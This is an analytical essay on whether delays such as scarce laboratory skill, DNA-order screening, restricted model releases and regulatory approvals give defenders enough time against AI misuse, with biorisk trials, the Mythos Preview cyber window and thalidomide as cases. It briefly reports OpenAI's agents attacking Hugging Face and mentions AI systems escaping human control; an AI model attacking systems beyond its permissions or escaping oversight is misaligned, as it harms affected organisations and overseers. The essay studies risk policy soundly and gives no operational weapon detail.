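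The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and supplies, errors that novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn some skills better by watching. Within the AI group, participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

The trial also casts doubt on experts' beliefs about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this task to depend on personal instruction. Other tasks proved much harder than expected. Nine of the 153 participants (about 6%) completed the core tasks, five of them without AI, so argument B is not true of every novice. That 6% doesn't measure how many people could make a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some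 tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project.

### Why an old null result is weak evidence

Most of the models in the trial are now about a year and a half old, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The trial measured how much those models helped those participants, but a newer model may no longer make the errors that held them back. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

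Anthropic's tests of written planning show how quickly such results can change. In a trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average. People using Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, scored 1.53 times as high. Those using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both released that May, scored 1.70 and 2.53 times as high as the internet group, respectively.

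Every participant using Opus 4 still made critical errors. But Anthropic had set a threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times the internet group's score, and the trial was too imprecise to show that Opus 4 was below it. Opus 4 users scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 even if the internet group's score was exact. Anthropic added the safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" step (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

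*AI and biological risk* reports that a trial of Meta's older Llama 3 had found no significant benefit for people planning an attack. The two companies' trials differed in more than the model, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly. Still, anyone who had relied on the Llama result to judge Opus 4 would have been too confident. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a similar change. In December 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere concluded, partly from OpenAI's tests, that current models posed no immediate risk, but by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its own assessment.

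Positive results stay useful for longer than null results, because if an older model helped people, a more capable one probably helps them at least as much. Anthropic's February report therefore used Opus 4's score for the newer Opus 4.6 instead of repeating the trial, and kept the stronger safeguards on both. An old null result doesn't justify weaker safeguards on a newer model, which may be more capable.

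Even a recent planning trial leaves out work with living material, as do computer-based studies. One of these, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), recruited 10 people without a science background for written questions and 47 with science and programming skills for computing tasks. Models do very well on such questions and tasks. On one virology test with images, human experts scored 22.1% and the best Claude model in the February report scored 48.3%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on that test before Hong and colleagues found so little benefit in the laboratory.

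### Averages and the skilled minority

AI can help a few novices a lot while improving the group's average only modestly. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people have a 5% chance of completing a difficult task, with or without AI. The other five have some relevant training, and AI raises their chance from 20% to 80%. The expected number of successes rises from 5.75 to 8.75, or about 1.5 times. A trial the size of the one Hong and colleagues ran would usually miss this effect, even though AI had quadrupled the chances of the people most likely to succeed.

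Their trial excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it could not study this minority directly. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI gave more help to participants who knew more biology, but they could check this only for growing cells, and nearly all participants were beginners.

Reviewing Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) isn't very worried by an average improvement of 1.42 times, since AI will speed up most mental work. He worries more about AI enabling people to do something they otherwise couldn't do at all.

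Some potential attackers already have the laboratory skill. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Argument B doesn't apply to these states, and evidence about undergraduates can't show how much AI would speed up their work.

### How Anthropic's thresholds use the barrier

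Anthropic's scaling policy has two thresholds for these weapons. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. Argument B concerns a similar question. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its best models might meet this threshold, and that it was uncertain partly because experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge. It now treats several models as having this ability, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model.

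For known biological weapons, Anthropic now relies on filters and restricted access, rather than novices' lack of skill, to call a model safe. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

But assumptions about laboratory work still shape those safeguards. The February report assumes that making a weapon takes months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers along the way. Anthropic therefore concentrates on jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that work repeatedly, and worries less about those that work only briefly, although it admits it is not confident about this. Mowshowitz objects that an attacker may be held up by only one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve.

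This disagreement affects how to judge a mistake Anthropic disclosed in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not cover about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. If Mowshowitz is right about single conversations, the search result is still reassuring, but the short length of the conversations is not.

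The second threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. In February, it covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic reworded it in May 2026, and the August report applied the new version. A model now meets the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A well-funded team must be able to use it for the whole project, from design to deployment, when with only the best AI models of 2023 the team would have needed to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The fixed 2023 baseline keeps the comparison from shifting as people get used to better models.

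Anthropic said it changed the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is broader in that it covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, while the old wording required far more. But a model must do much more to meet it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may now significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that degree of help could have been enough, depending on how destructive the weapons were.

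Mowshowitz thinks a model replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that scenario. METR raised a similar objection to Anthropic's argument about automated research. Even if a model couldn't replace a leading specialist, it could help a weapons programme that already employs one work three times as fast.

The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agree that it probably falls below the new threshold. They are less satisfied with the evidence, which depends heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. They also criticise Anthropic for not asking anyone outside the company to check the conclusion before release.

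The August report also gives numerical estimates of the risk. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts to make such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Laboratory skill affects the chance of success, which Mowshowitz points out also depends on how much AI helps. If AI raised that chance from 2% to 10%, the total risk would be five times as high, even if nobody's intentions had changed.

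### Is the barrier getting weaker?

People who think the barrier remains strong can point to the history, the few successes in the laboratory trial and the critical errors in the written plans. They can also cite experts Anthropic interviewed for its August report, who thought AI had not yet done much to shorten biotechnology development, largely because of physical bottlenecks. If trained scientists with good laboratories and no need for secrecy still have to wait for experiments, an attacker probably does too.

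Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They argue that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight and that models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. The internet group's success at growing cells lends some support to their first claim. Their second goes beyond the evidence from the laboratory trial, which tested separate tasks and found that most people failed even with AI.

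The evidence is consistent with a barrier that still stops most novices but is lower than it was. Nobody has measured how much lower it is for the newest models. Argument B can therefore support a claim about timing that holds only for a short time, but not a safety claim about a model that people will still be using in two years.

Better guidance could lower the barrier further. In the trial, people had to describe their problem in words or upload a picture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. An assistant that watched the work through a camera and pointed out mistakes could teach some of what people now learn from videos or an instructor. Novices will also become better at using AI than the trial's participants, who had only four hours of training in it.

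Contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, and automated laboratories, which use robots for much of the handling, could reduce the manual skill an attacker needs. Stopping an attacker would then depend on whether the laboratory asks who the customer is and what the work is for. A safety case that relies on novices' lack of manual skill should therefore cover the checks these laboratories make before they accept a job.

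### Screening orders for DNA

A shortage of skill can delay an attack, but the shortage shrinks as people and their tools improve. Screening of DNA orders could remain a barrier for longer. Researchers usually order custom DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check the customer's identity. If they find a match, they ask what the DNA is for before they ship anything.

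Screening controls access to materials, so better laboratory advice from chatbots doesn't by itself weaken it. It applies equally to skilled customers and novices.

The effectiveness of screening DNA orders depends on how many suppliers take part. If companies with 90% of the market screen their orders, they don't necessarily stop 90% of attackers, because an attacker can look for a company in the other 10%. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA need similar controls, or attackers could use them to avoid screening.

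AI can also weaken the screening. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins in ways that some screening software missed. After suppliers updated the software, it caught most of the altered versions but not all. New kinds of weapon are the hardest to detect because a database of known dangers may contain nothing similar.

Screening can become a lasting defence only if every supplier does it and keeps its software up to date. A developer that cites screening in a safety case should report what share of recent test orders got through, both at the least careful suppliers and at the best.

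## Calculating whether the time bought is enough

Screening of DNA orders could keep working after the shortage of laboratory skill ends, but only if suppliers have it in place by then. If AI will be able to coach a novice through the laboratory work three years from now, but getting every supplier to screen its orders takes five years, there would be two years with neither barrier fully in place.

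Every argument from delay depends on the time bought being longer than the time needed. The time bought is how long the friction holds back the harm, and the time needed is how long it takes to notice the danger and put a lasting defence in place. If the time needed isn't shorter, the delay only postpones the harm and doesn't protect people from it.

### Delay counts only after detection

Engineers who protect buildings such as nuclear plants have long worked by this rule. A fence or a locked door slows an intruder, but the engineers count only the delay after an alarm goes off, because guards don't set out until they know about the intruder.

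Suppose an intruder needs one minute to climb a fence, three to force a door and six to open a safe, and the guards take seven minutes to arrive. An alarm on the fence gives the guards ten minutes, so they arrive with three to spare. An alarm on the safe gives them six, so they arrive a minute late. If the only alarm is on the safe, a fence that takes 20 minutes to climb makes no difference, because the intruder climbs it undetected.

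OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face nine days before OpenAI found evidence that the agents were responsible. Any friction that slowed the agents during those nine days gave OpenAI no time to respond, although Hugging Face noticed the breach sooner.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied the same rule between governments. Negotiators used a measure called breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. Before the deal, US officials estimated it at two or three months. The deal reduced Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that breakout would take about a year, and it gave international inspectors close access to the enrichment plants. Other governments would have about eleven months to respond if inspectors noticed a breakout after one month, but they might have almost no time left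 if inspectors visited only once a year.

Eleven months also had to be long enough for an effective response. It was more than enough time to prepare air strikes, but the sanctions that led Iran to negotiate had taken years to work. The delay depended on the deal staying in force. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2024 US officials estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks.

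An AI developer could describe a delay in the same form, by stating how many months it lasts, which event starts it, who would notice that event, and what they would do with the time left.

### Mosca's inequality

Some harms begin before the delay ends. Encryption protects medical records with a mathematical problem that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly. Organisations can switch to quantum-safe encryption, but the change is slow. The US standards agency NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024, and organisations still have to find and replace the old encryption in all their systems.

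The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for deciding when to start. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the switch will take, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. An organisation is in trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose the quantum computer is 15 years away and the switch takes 8 years. A retailer whose secrets matter for 2 years needs 10 years in total, so it has 5 to spare. A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years needs 28, so it is already 13 years late. Someone can copy its encrypted records today, store them and read them in 15 years, when they should still be secret.

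Someone who compared only *y* with *z* would have concluded that the hospital had 7 years to spare. The same mistake is possible with AI wherever people can do something irreversible during the delay. Publishing model weights is one example, and a defence against their misuse has to be ready in time for whatever attackers eventually do with them.

If nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, *x* is zero, and *z* − *y* is the latest safe time to start work. If a harm is ten years away and a law takes seven years to come fully into effect, as the EU's AI Act will have done, a government can wait three years before proposing it. Argument C, "Adoption takes decades, so new rules can wait," gives only the time until the harm, not the time the law would take. If the first careless users could cause the harm after five years, the government should have proposed the law two years ago.

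### The chance that the defence is ready in time

In practice, nobody knows either time exactly, so a reviewer needs the chance that the defence comes first. A simple model gives each time an exponential distribution, which means that the event is equally likely in every coming month, however long people have already waited for it. Let *w* be the average time bought and *n* the average time needed. In any short period, the chance that the delay ends is proportional to 1/*w*, and the chance that the defence becomes ready is proportional to 1/*n*. If the two times are independent, the defence comes first with probability

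(1/*n*) ÷ (1/*n* + 1/*w*) = *w* ÷ (*w* + *n*)

| Situation | Average time bought | Average time needed | Chance that the defence is ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 months | 18 months | 40% |
| Twice the time bought | 24 months | 18 months | 57% |
| Half the time needed | 12 months | 9 months | 57% |
| Both improvements | 24 months | 9 months | 73% |
| AI halves both times | 6 months | 9 months | 40% |
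| AI halves only the time bought | 6 months | 18 months | 25% |
| Nobody works on a defence | Any length | Never ready | 0% |

Speeding up the defence by some factor helps as much as lengthening the delay by the same factor. A developer that can't make a regulator slower or a criminal less skilled may still be able to halve the time the defence needs, for instance by funding it. Faster AI doesn't lower the odds if it speeds up both sides equally. But for a 90% chance that the defence is ready in time, the time bought has to average nine times the time needed, which is thirteen and a half years for an 18-month defence.

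Late detection lowers the odds further. Suppose the 18 months cover only the work on the defence, and nobody notices the danger for the first six months. The delay has a 61% chance of lasting through those six months, so the chance that the defence is ready in time falls from 40% to 24%.

The exponential model suits breakthroughs and accidents better than building projects. A vaccine factory that takes 18 months on average has almost no chance of opening in its first month, but the model allows it. If the defence took exactly 18 months, it would always be late with a delay of exactly 12 months and always in time with a delay of exactly 24. The better people know the two times, the more it matters which is longer. The times may also be linked. When AI progress is fast, attackers may catch up early while defenders have to redesign an outdated defence, which would make the true chance of being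 in time lower than the formula gives.

### What a delay achieves without a defence

A second calculation compares the risk if a defence is ready when the delay ends with the risk if it isn't. Suppose a capability creates a constant hazard of 10% a year once it is in use. The chance of harm from a constant hazard *h* over *t* years is 1 − e^(−*h* × *t*). The table assumes that a three-year delay removes the hazard completely while it lasts, and that the defence cuts the hazard to 1% a year.

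| What happens | Chance of harm within 10 years | Chance of harm within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No delay and no defence | 63% | 95% |
| Three years' delay, no defence | 50% | 93% |
| No delay, defence ready after three years | 31% | 43% |
| Three years' delay, defence ready when it ends | 7% | 24% |

The delay alone lowers the risk by 13 percentage points over ten years, but by only about 2 over 30 years. Part of the ten-year reduction comes from postponing harm past year ten. The defence keeps its value over the longer period, and the delay adds to that value by lowering the risk while people build the defence.

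We can combine the two calculations. If the defence has a 40% chance of being ready when the three years end, and otherwise never arrives, the ten-year risk is 40% of 7% plus 60% of 50%, or about 33%. Raising that chance to 57% lowers the risk to about 25%. Anyone who cites the 7% figure in a safety case therefore has to show both that the delay will last and that the defence will be ready when it ends.

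### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time available for building such defences an "adaptation buffer". It is the period between the best models reaching a dangerous capability and widely available models matching them, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The first developer to reach such a capability usually spends a great deal on it, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. For example, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

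Toner argues against trying to prevent dangerous capabilities from ever spreading. As costs fall, a government that tried this would have to monitor ever smaller computers and more people, and it would still fail. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer instead. Developers can delay the wide release of a new capability, which moves the end of the buffer later, and forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, which moves its start earlier. Like the alarm on the fence, an earlier forecast lets defenders use more of the delay.

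By 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Anyone who relies on that buffer should therefore be able to say how defenders have used it since.

Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. It could be too short if a new technique suddenly made models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or if power companies were very slow to update their security. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

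Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible defences by where they act. Take a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example by hiding staff contact details.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to spot such emails.
- Remedy limits the damage after it succeeds, for example by compensating the victims.

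The hazard calculation counts only whether the harm happens, so it leaves out remedies. They can still be valuable, and some take less time to arrange than a defence that stops every attack.

To keep up, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the result, then start again. Bernardi and colleagues warn that people may know the right response for a long time without carrying it out. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recounts that road deaths rose with the number of cars through much of the twentieth century and began to fall only around 1970, after changes such as seat belts, speed limits and new attitudes to drinking and driving. These examples support the view that societies do adapt, but a few extra months would have been very little of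 the time they needed.

### Learning while waiting

People can also use the extra time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a firm that decides each period how far to scale up a new technology. The technology is either good or bad for society, nobody knows which, and the firm can't scale it back down.

The firm learns by doing and by waiting. It learns by doing when it scales up, because wider use reveals problems, but by then it may have irreversibly spread something harmful. It learns by waiting because some side effects take years to appear, but waiting postpones any benefits. Some side effects may appear only after both wide use and a long wait.

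An example much simpler than their model shows why the learning matters. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing society 10 units of benefit a year and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm a year, over ten years.

| Choice | Expected value to society |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Wait a year, learn which it is, release only if good | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |

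The same one-year delay loses 2 units if people learn nothing and gains 52 if they learn the truth. But a firm that receives all the benefit and bears only a tenth of the harm expects 74 units from releasing at once and 72 from waiting to learn, so it doesn't wait.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit" for such a firm. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The firm can choose any level below the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has.

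Their first theorem is that, within the limits of the model, this cap gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the firm privately learns and however strongly its incentives favour risk. The cap works even though the firm may know more than the regulator, because the firm cares less about the harm than society does. If the firm goes slower than the cap, its reason for caution would also be reason enough for society.

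The paper's second theorem is that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the regulator would never have reason to replace the adaptive cap later, and that this is true of no other rule with the same guarantee. A firm therefore can't gain by expecting the regulator to change its mind.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to cover defences. A bad technology can become good as people learn to mitigate its harms, but this may happen more slowly once the technology is in wide use. In that case, adopting it slowly gives people more time to build defences and makes that work easier.

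Passive friction has few of these advantages. A hospital's slow purchasing process delays good and bad software alike, and it doesn't get slower when evidence of danger appears. The cap also has practical problems. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a regulator can measure the scale of a technology, see it in time and enforce the limit, and they leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

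They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Even without that attack, the absence of harm would not settle whether a pause was sensible in 2023, just as a year without a fire does not show that buying insurance was a mistake.

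### The costs of delay

The most obvious drawback of delay is that people go without the benefits. If an AI tool would save 1,000 lives a year, holding it back for three years means 3,000 people die who would have been saved. In the hazard example, adding the delay to a defence that takes three years to build lowers the ten-year risk from 31% to 7%. Counting only lives, that reduction would justify the delay only if the harm would kill more than about 12,500 people. A developer can often reduce the loss by delaying only the dangerous use, or by giving defenders access first.

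Delay can also let unused capability build up. If organisations hold off for three years while models keep improving, they may then adopt three years of improvements at once. With no experience of the weaker versions, they would have missed what Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by doing. This is a serious objection to a delay that stops all use, but a weaker one to gradual release. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release models in stages, which lets people find problems while there are still few users.

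Complacency is harder to guard against. If attackers need a year to make use of a new capability, the first year will be quiet whether or not the capability is dangerous. But people may be reassured by this and stop funding the defence, which would then have no chance of being ready. Progress on the defence is therefore more useful to track during a delay than the number of attacks.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks, and the distinction affects the whole calculation. State risks build up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. The risk of an asteroid strike is a state risk, since two centuries without a way to deflect asteroids are about twice as dangerous as a single century. Step risks come from making a transition, such as the first development of AI far more capable than people. A step risk ends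 when the transition does, and its size depends mainly on how well people prepared.

Waiting adds to state risks, and it reduces a step risk only if people use the time to prepare. Suppose the transition to very powerful AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and other dangers, which such AI could remove, add 0.1% a year. Waiting three years without preparing raises the total risk to about 10.3%. If preparation in those years halves the risk of the transition, the total falls to about 5.3%. But if the other dangers add 1% a year and preparation lowers the risk of the transition by only two percentage points, waiting slightly increases the total.

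The 10% yearly hazard in the earlier table is a state risk, so delay alone lowered the ten-year figure a little. Against a step risk, delay alone changes only the date. Anyone who wants to slow AI development, as several 2026 proposals would, should therefore say what people will have finished by the time it speeds up again.

### How much time the restricted release of Mythos Preview bought

Anthropic tried to create an adaptation buffer in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, named 11 partners that would get the model for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access.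 About 150 more were due to join from June, many in sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

Anthropic's own estimates suggested that there would be too little time to finish defending the world's computer systems. It wrote in April that this "might take years", and on 2 June it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

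The length of the window depends on what counts as comparable and on who has it.

| What became available | When | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company's model with similar test results (GPT-5.5) | By early May | Within a month |
| A downloadable model that could complete the same simulated attack (Kimi K3) | Weights due by 27 July | Under 4 months |
| A downloadable match, if such models trail by 6 to 7 months | October or November | 6 to 7 months |
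| Comparable models at many companies, by Anthropic's forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the institute's hardest set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. The delay therefore no longer depends on Anthropic alone, though it can continue if OpenAI also restricts access or adds safeguards.

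Downloadable models matter more, since users can remove their safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 completed the same simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and the evaluators gave the model initial access. It was well behind on harder work, achieving no full exploits in 41 tasks while the leading US models managed 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

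Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares models on a combined index instead of a single test. If its estimate of the lag is right, a downloadable model would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long the restriction kept this level of skill from people no company was supervising.

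In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, attackers could already have used those models to look for flaws, so restricting Mythos Preview bought almost no time against that use. Ho (2026) partly agrees in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Ho's review of the public evidence found an unclear practical gain in finding flaws, but a real jump in exploiting them, about seven months ahead of the trend. The restriction is therefore easier to justify as a way to keep attackers from getting exploits than as a way to keep them from finding flaws.

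### What defenders did with the time

Organisations that maintain their own software quickly used Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. The total kept growing in June and July. Anthropic surveyed some of the partners and counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

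That count covers flaws found, but this test depends on the number fixed, because attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is fixed. The figures for fixes come mostly from open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that it was early, since the industry customarily allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

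Progress remained slow after the 90 days. Anthropic keeps a public list of its open-source findings, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed the version of 2 November. Of 37,966 possible flaws, the list marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is too harsh, because most of the findings had not yet been checked or reported to maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives figures for a fairer comparison. Maintainers had received about 5,100 of the flaws that remained after Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, so they had fixed about 4%. The list also misses some fixes. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice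 as many as the list marks as fixed. Even if maintainers had fixed all 442, the share would be under 9%.

Human review was the bottleneck. Anthropic wrote on 8 October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. That is roughly 1,000 a month since the launch, and reviewing the other 23,000 at that pace would take almost two more years. Anthropic then began to let maintainers scan their own projects and sort the results, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This removes Anthropic's queue but can lengthen the maintainers' queues. VulnCheck found in early November that, of 34 published reports on the widely used program curl, the maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and not yet assessed the other nine.

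The formula *w* ÷ (*w* + *n*) also gives the expected share of flaws that defenders fix before the window closes, so it can be used to compare the two groups. If the window averages six months and a company needs one month on average to find and fix a flaw in its own software, it can expect to fix 86% of them in time. If an open-source flaw takes two years on average to check, report and repair, the share is 20%. These averages are only illustrative, but they show how the same window can be long enough for Firefox and far too short for a library that one volunteer maintains. A fix protects only the users who install it, so installation time adds to *n* in both cases.

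VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or fixes may have reached users in time. We can infer little from this about the thousands of unpublished flaws, since attackers who find one have good reason to keep it secret.

The defence also has to last. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December two newer OpenAI models broke into a much better protected simulated network in every completed run, using routes the testers had not planted. Fixing every flaw Mythos Preview could find may still leave flaws that these models can find. Measures that don't depend on fixing each flaw, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or rewriting old programs in languages that rule out common errors, are likely to last longer but also take longer to put in place.

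Governments can also shorten or lengthen such a window. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) recount in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos in June, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. Such a ban gains time only if defenders keep their access, because otherwise it stops their work too.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins think defenders of important software might have needed only a few weeks' lead. That fits Mozilla's experience better than the open-source volunteers'. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect a biological equivalent of Mythos to be much harder to handle, because developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and setting up monitoring for new diseases all take a long time. If those preparations take three years and a developer can hold a model back for six months, the work has to begin at least two and a half years before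 the model exists.

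## Judging delays built on purpose, such as approvals and waiting periods

Some delays can last as long as the preparations take. A town creates a conditional delay when it deliberately closes a cracked bridge until the repairs pass an engineer's test. If snow had closed the bridge, the delay would be passive, and the bridge would reopen when the snow melted, whether or not anyone had fixed the crack.

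Slow purchasing committees and scarce laboratory skill are passive delays. If such a delay lasts 12 months on average and the defence takes 18, the defence has a 40% chance of being ready first, by the formula *w* ÷ (*w* + *n*). If a law instead keeps the product off the market until the defence is ready, the defence comes first unless legislators repeal the law, somebody gets round it, or an official wrongly decides that the defence works. If it takes ten years (120 months) on average for one of these failures to happen, the chance rises to 120 ÷ (120 + 18), or 87%.

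The two kinds of delay also need different evidence. For a passive delay, a reviewer has to forecast how quickly attackers, customers or researchers will move. For a conditional delay, the reviewer asks what the condition is, who decides whether it has been met, and what happens if nobody decides.

### Thalidomide in the United States

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

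At the time, a company had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling. Kelsey and two colleagues thought the evidence was poor. Many of the clinical reports read like testimonials, and Merrell knew little about how the body absorbed the drug. In November, just before the deadline, Kelsey wrote that the application was incomplete. Merrell sent more material, which started a new 60-day period, and Kelsey again found it inadequate.

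In February 1961, Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer handling Merrell's application to sell thalidomide, read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numb or tingling hands and feet after taking the drug for months. She asked Merrell about nerve damage. In May, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, since something that harmed an adult's nerves might harm a fetus. Merrell had none. Its representatives contacted the FDA about 50 times and complained to her superiors.

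In November 1961, the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal took the drug off the West German market later that month. Merrell withdrew its US application in March 1962. By the usual estimate, thalidomide injured about 10,000 babies worldwide.

If Kelsey had let the first 60 days run out, Merrell could have started selling thalidomide a year before Lenz's warning. But in November 1960 she did not know that the drug caused birth defects. She had established only that Merrell had not shown it to be safe, and the law let her block the sale on that ground without proving that the drug was dangerous.

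The decisive evidence against thalidomide came from births in countries where it was already on sale. If every country had waited, the danger might have stayed hidden until somebody tested the drug on pregnant animals. A regulator that holds back an AI model everywhere at once has to order tests during the delay, because there will be no evidence from countries already using the model.

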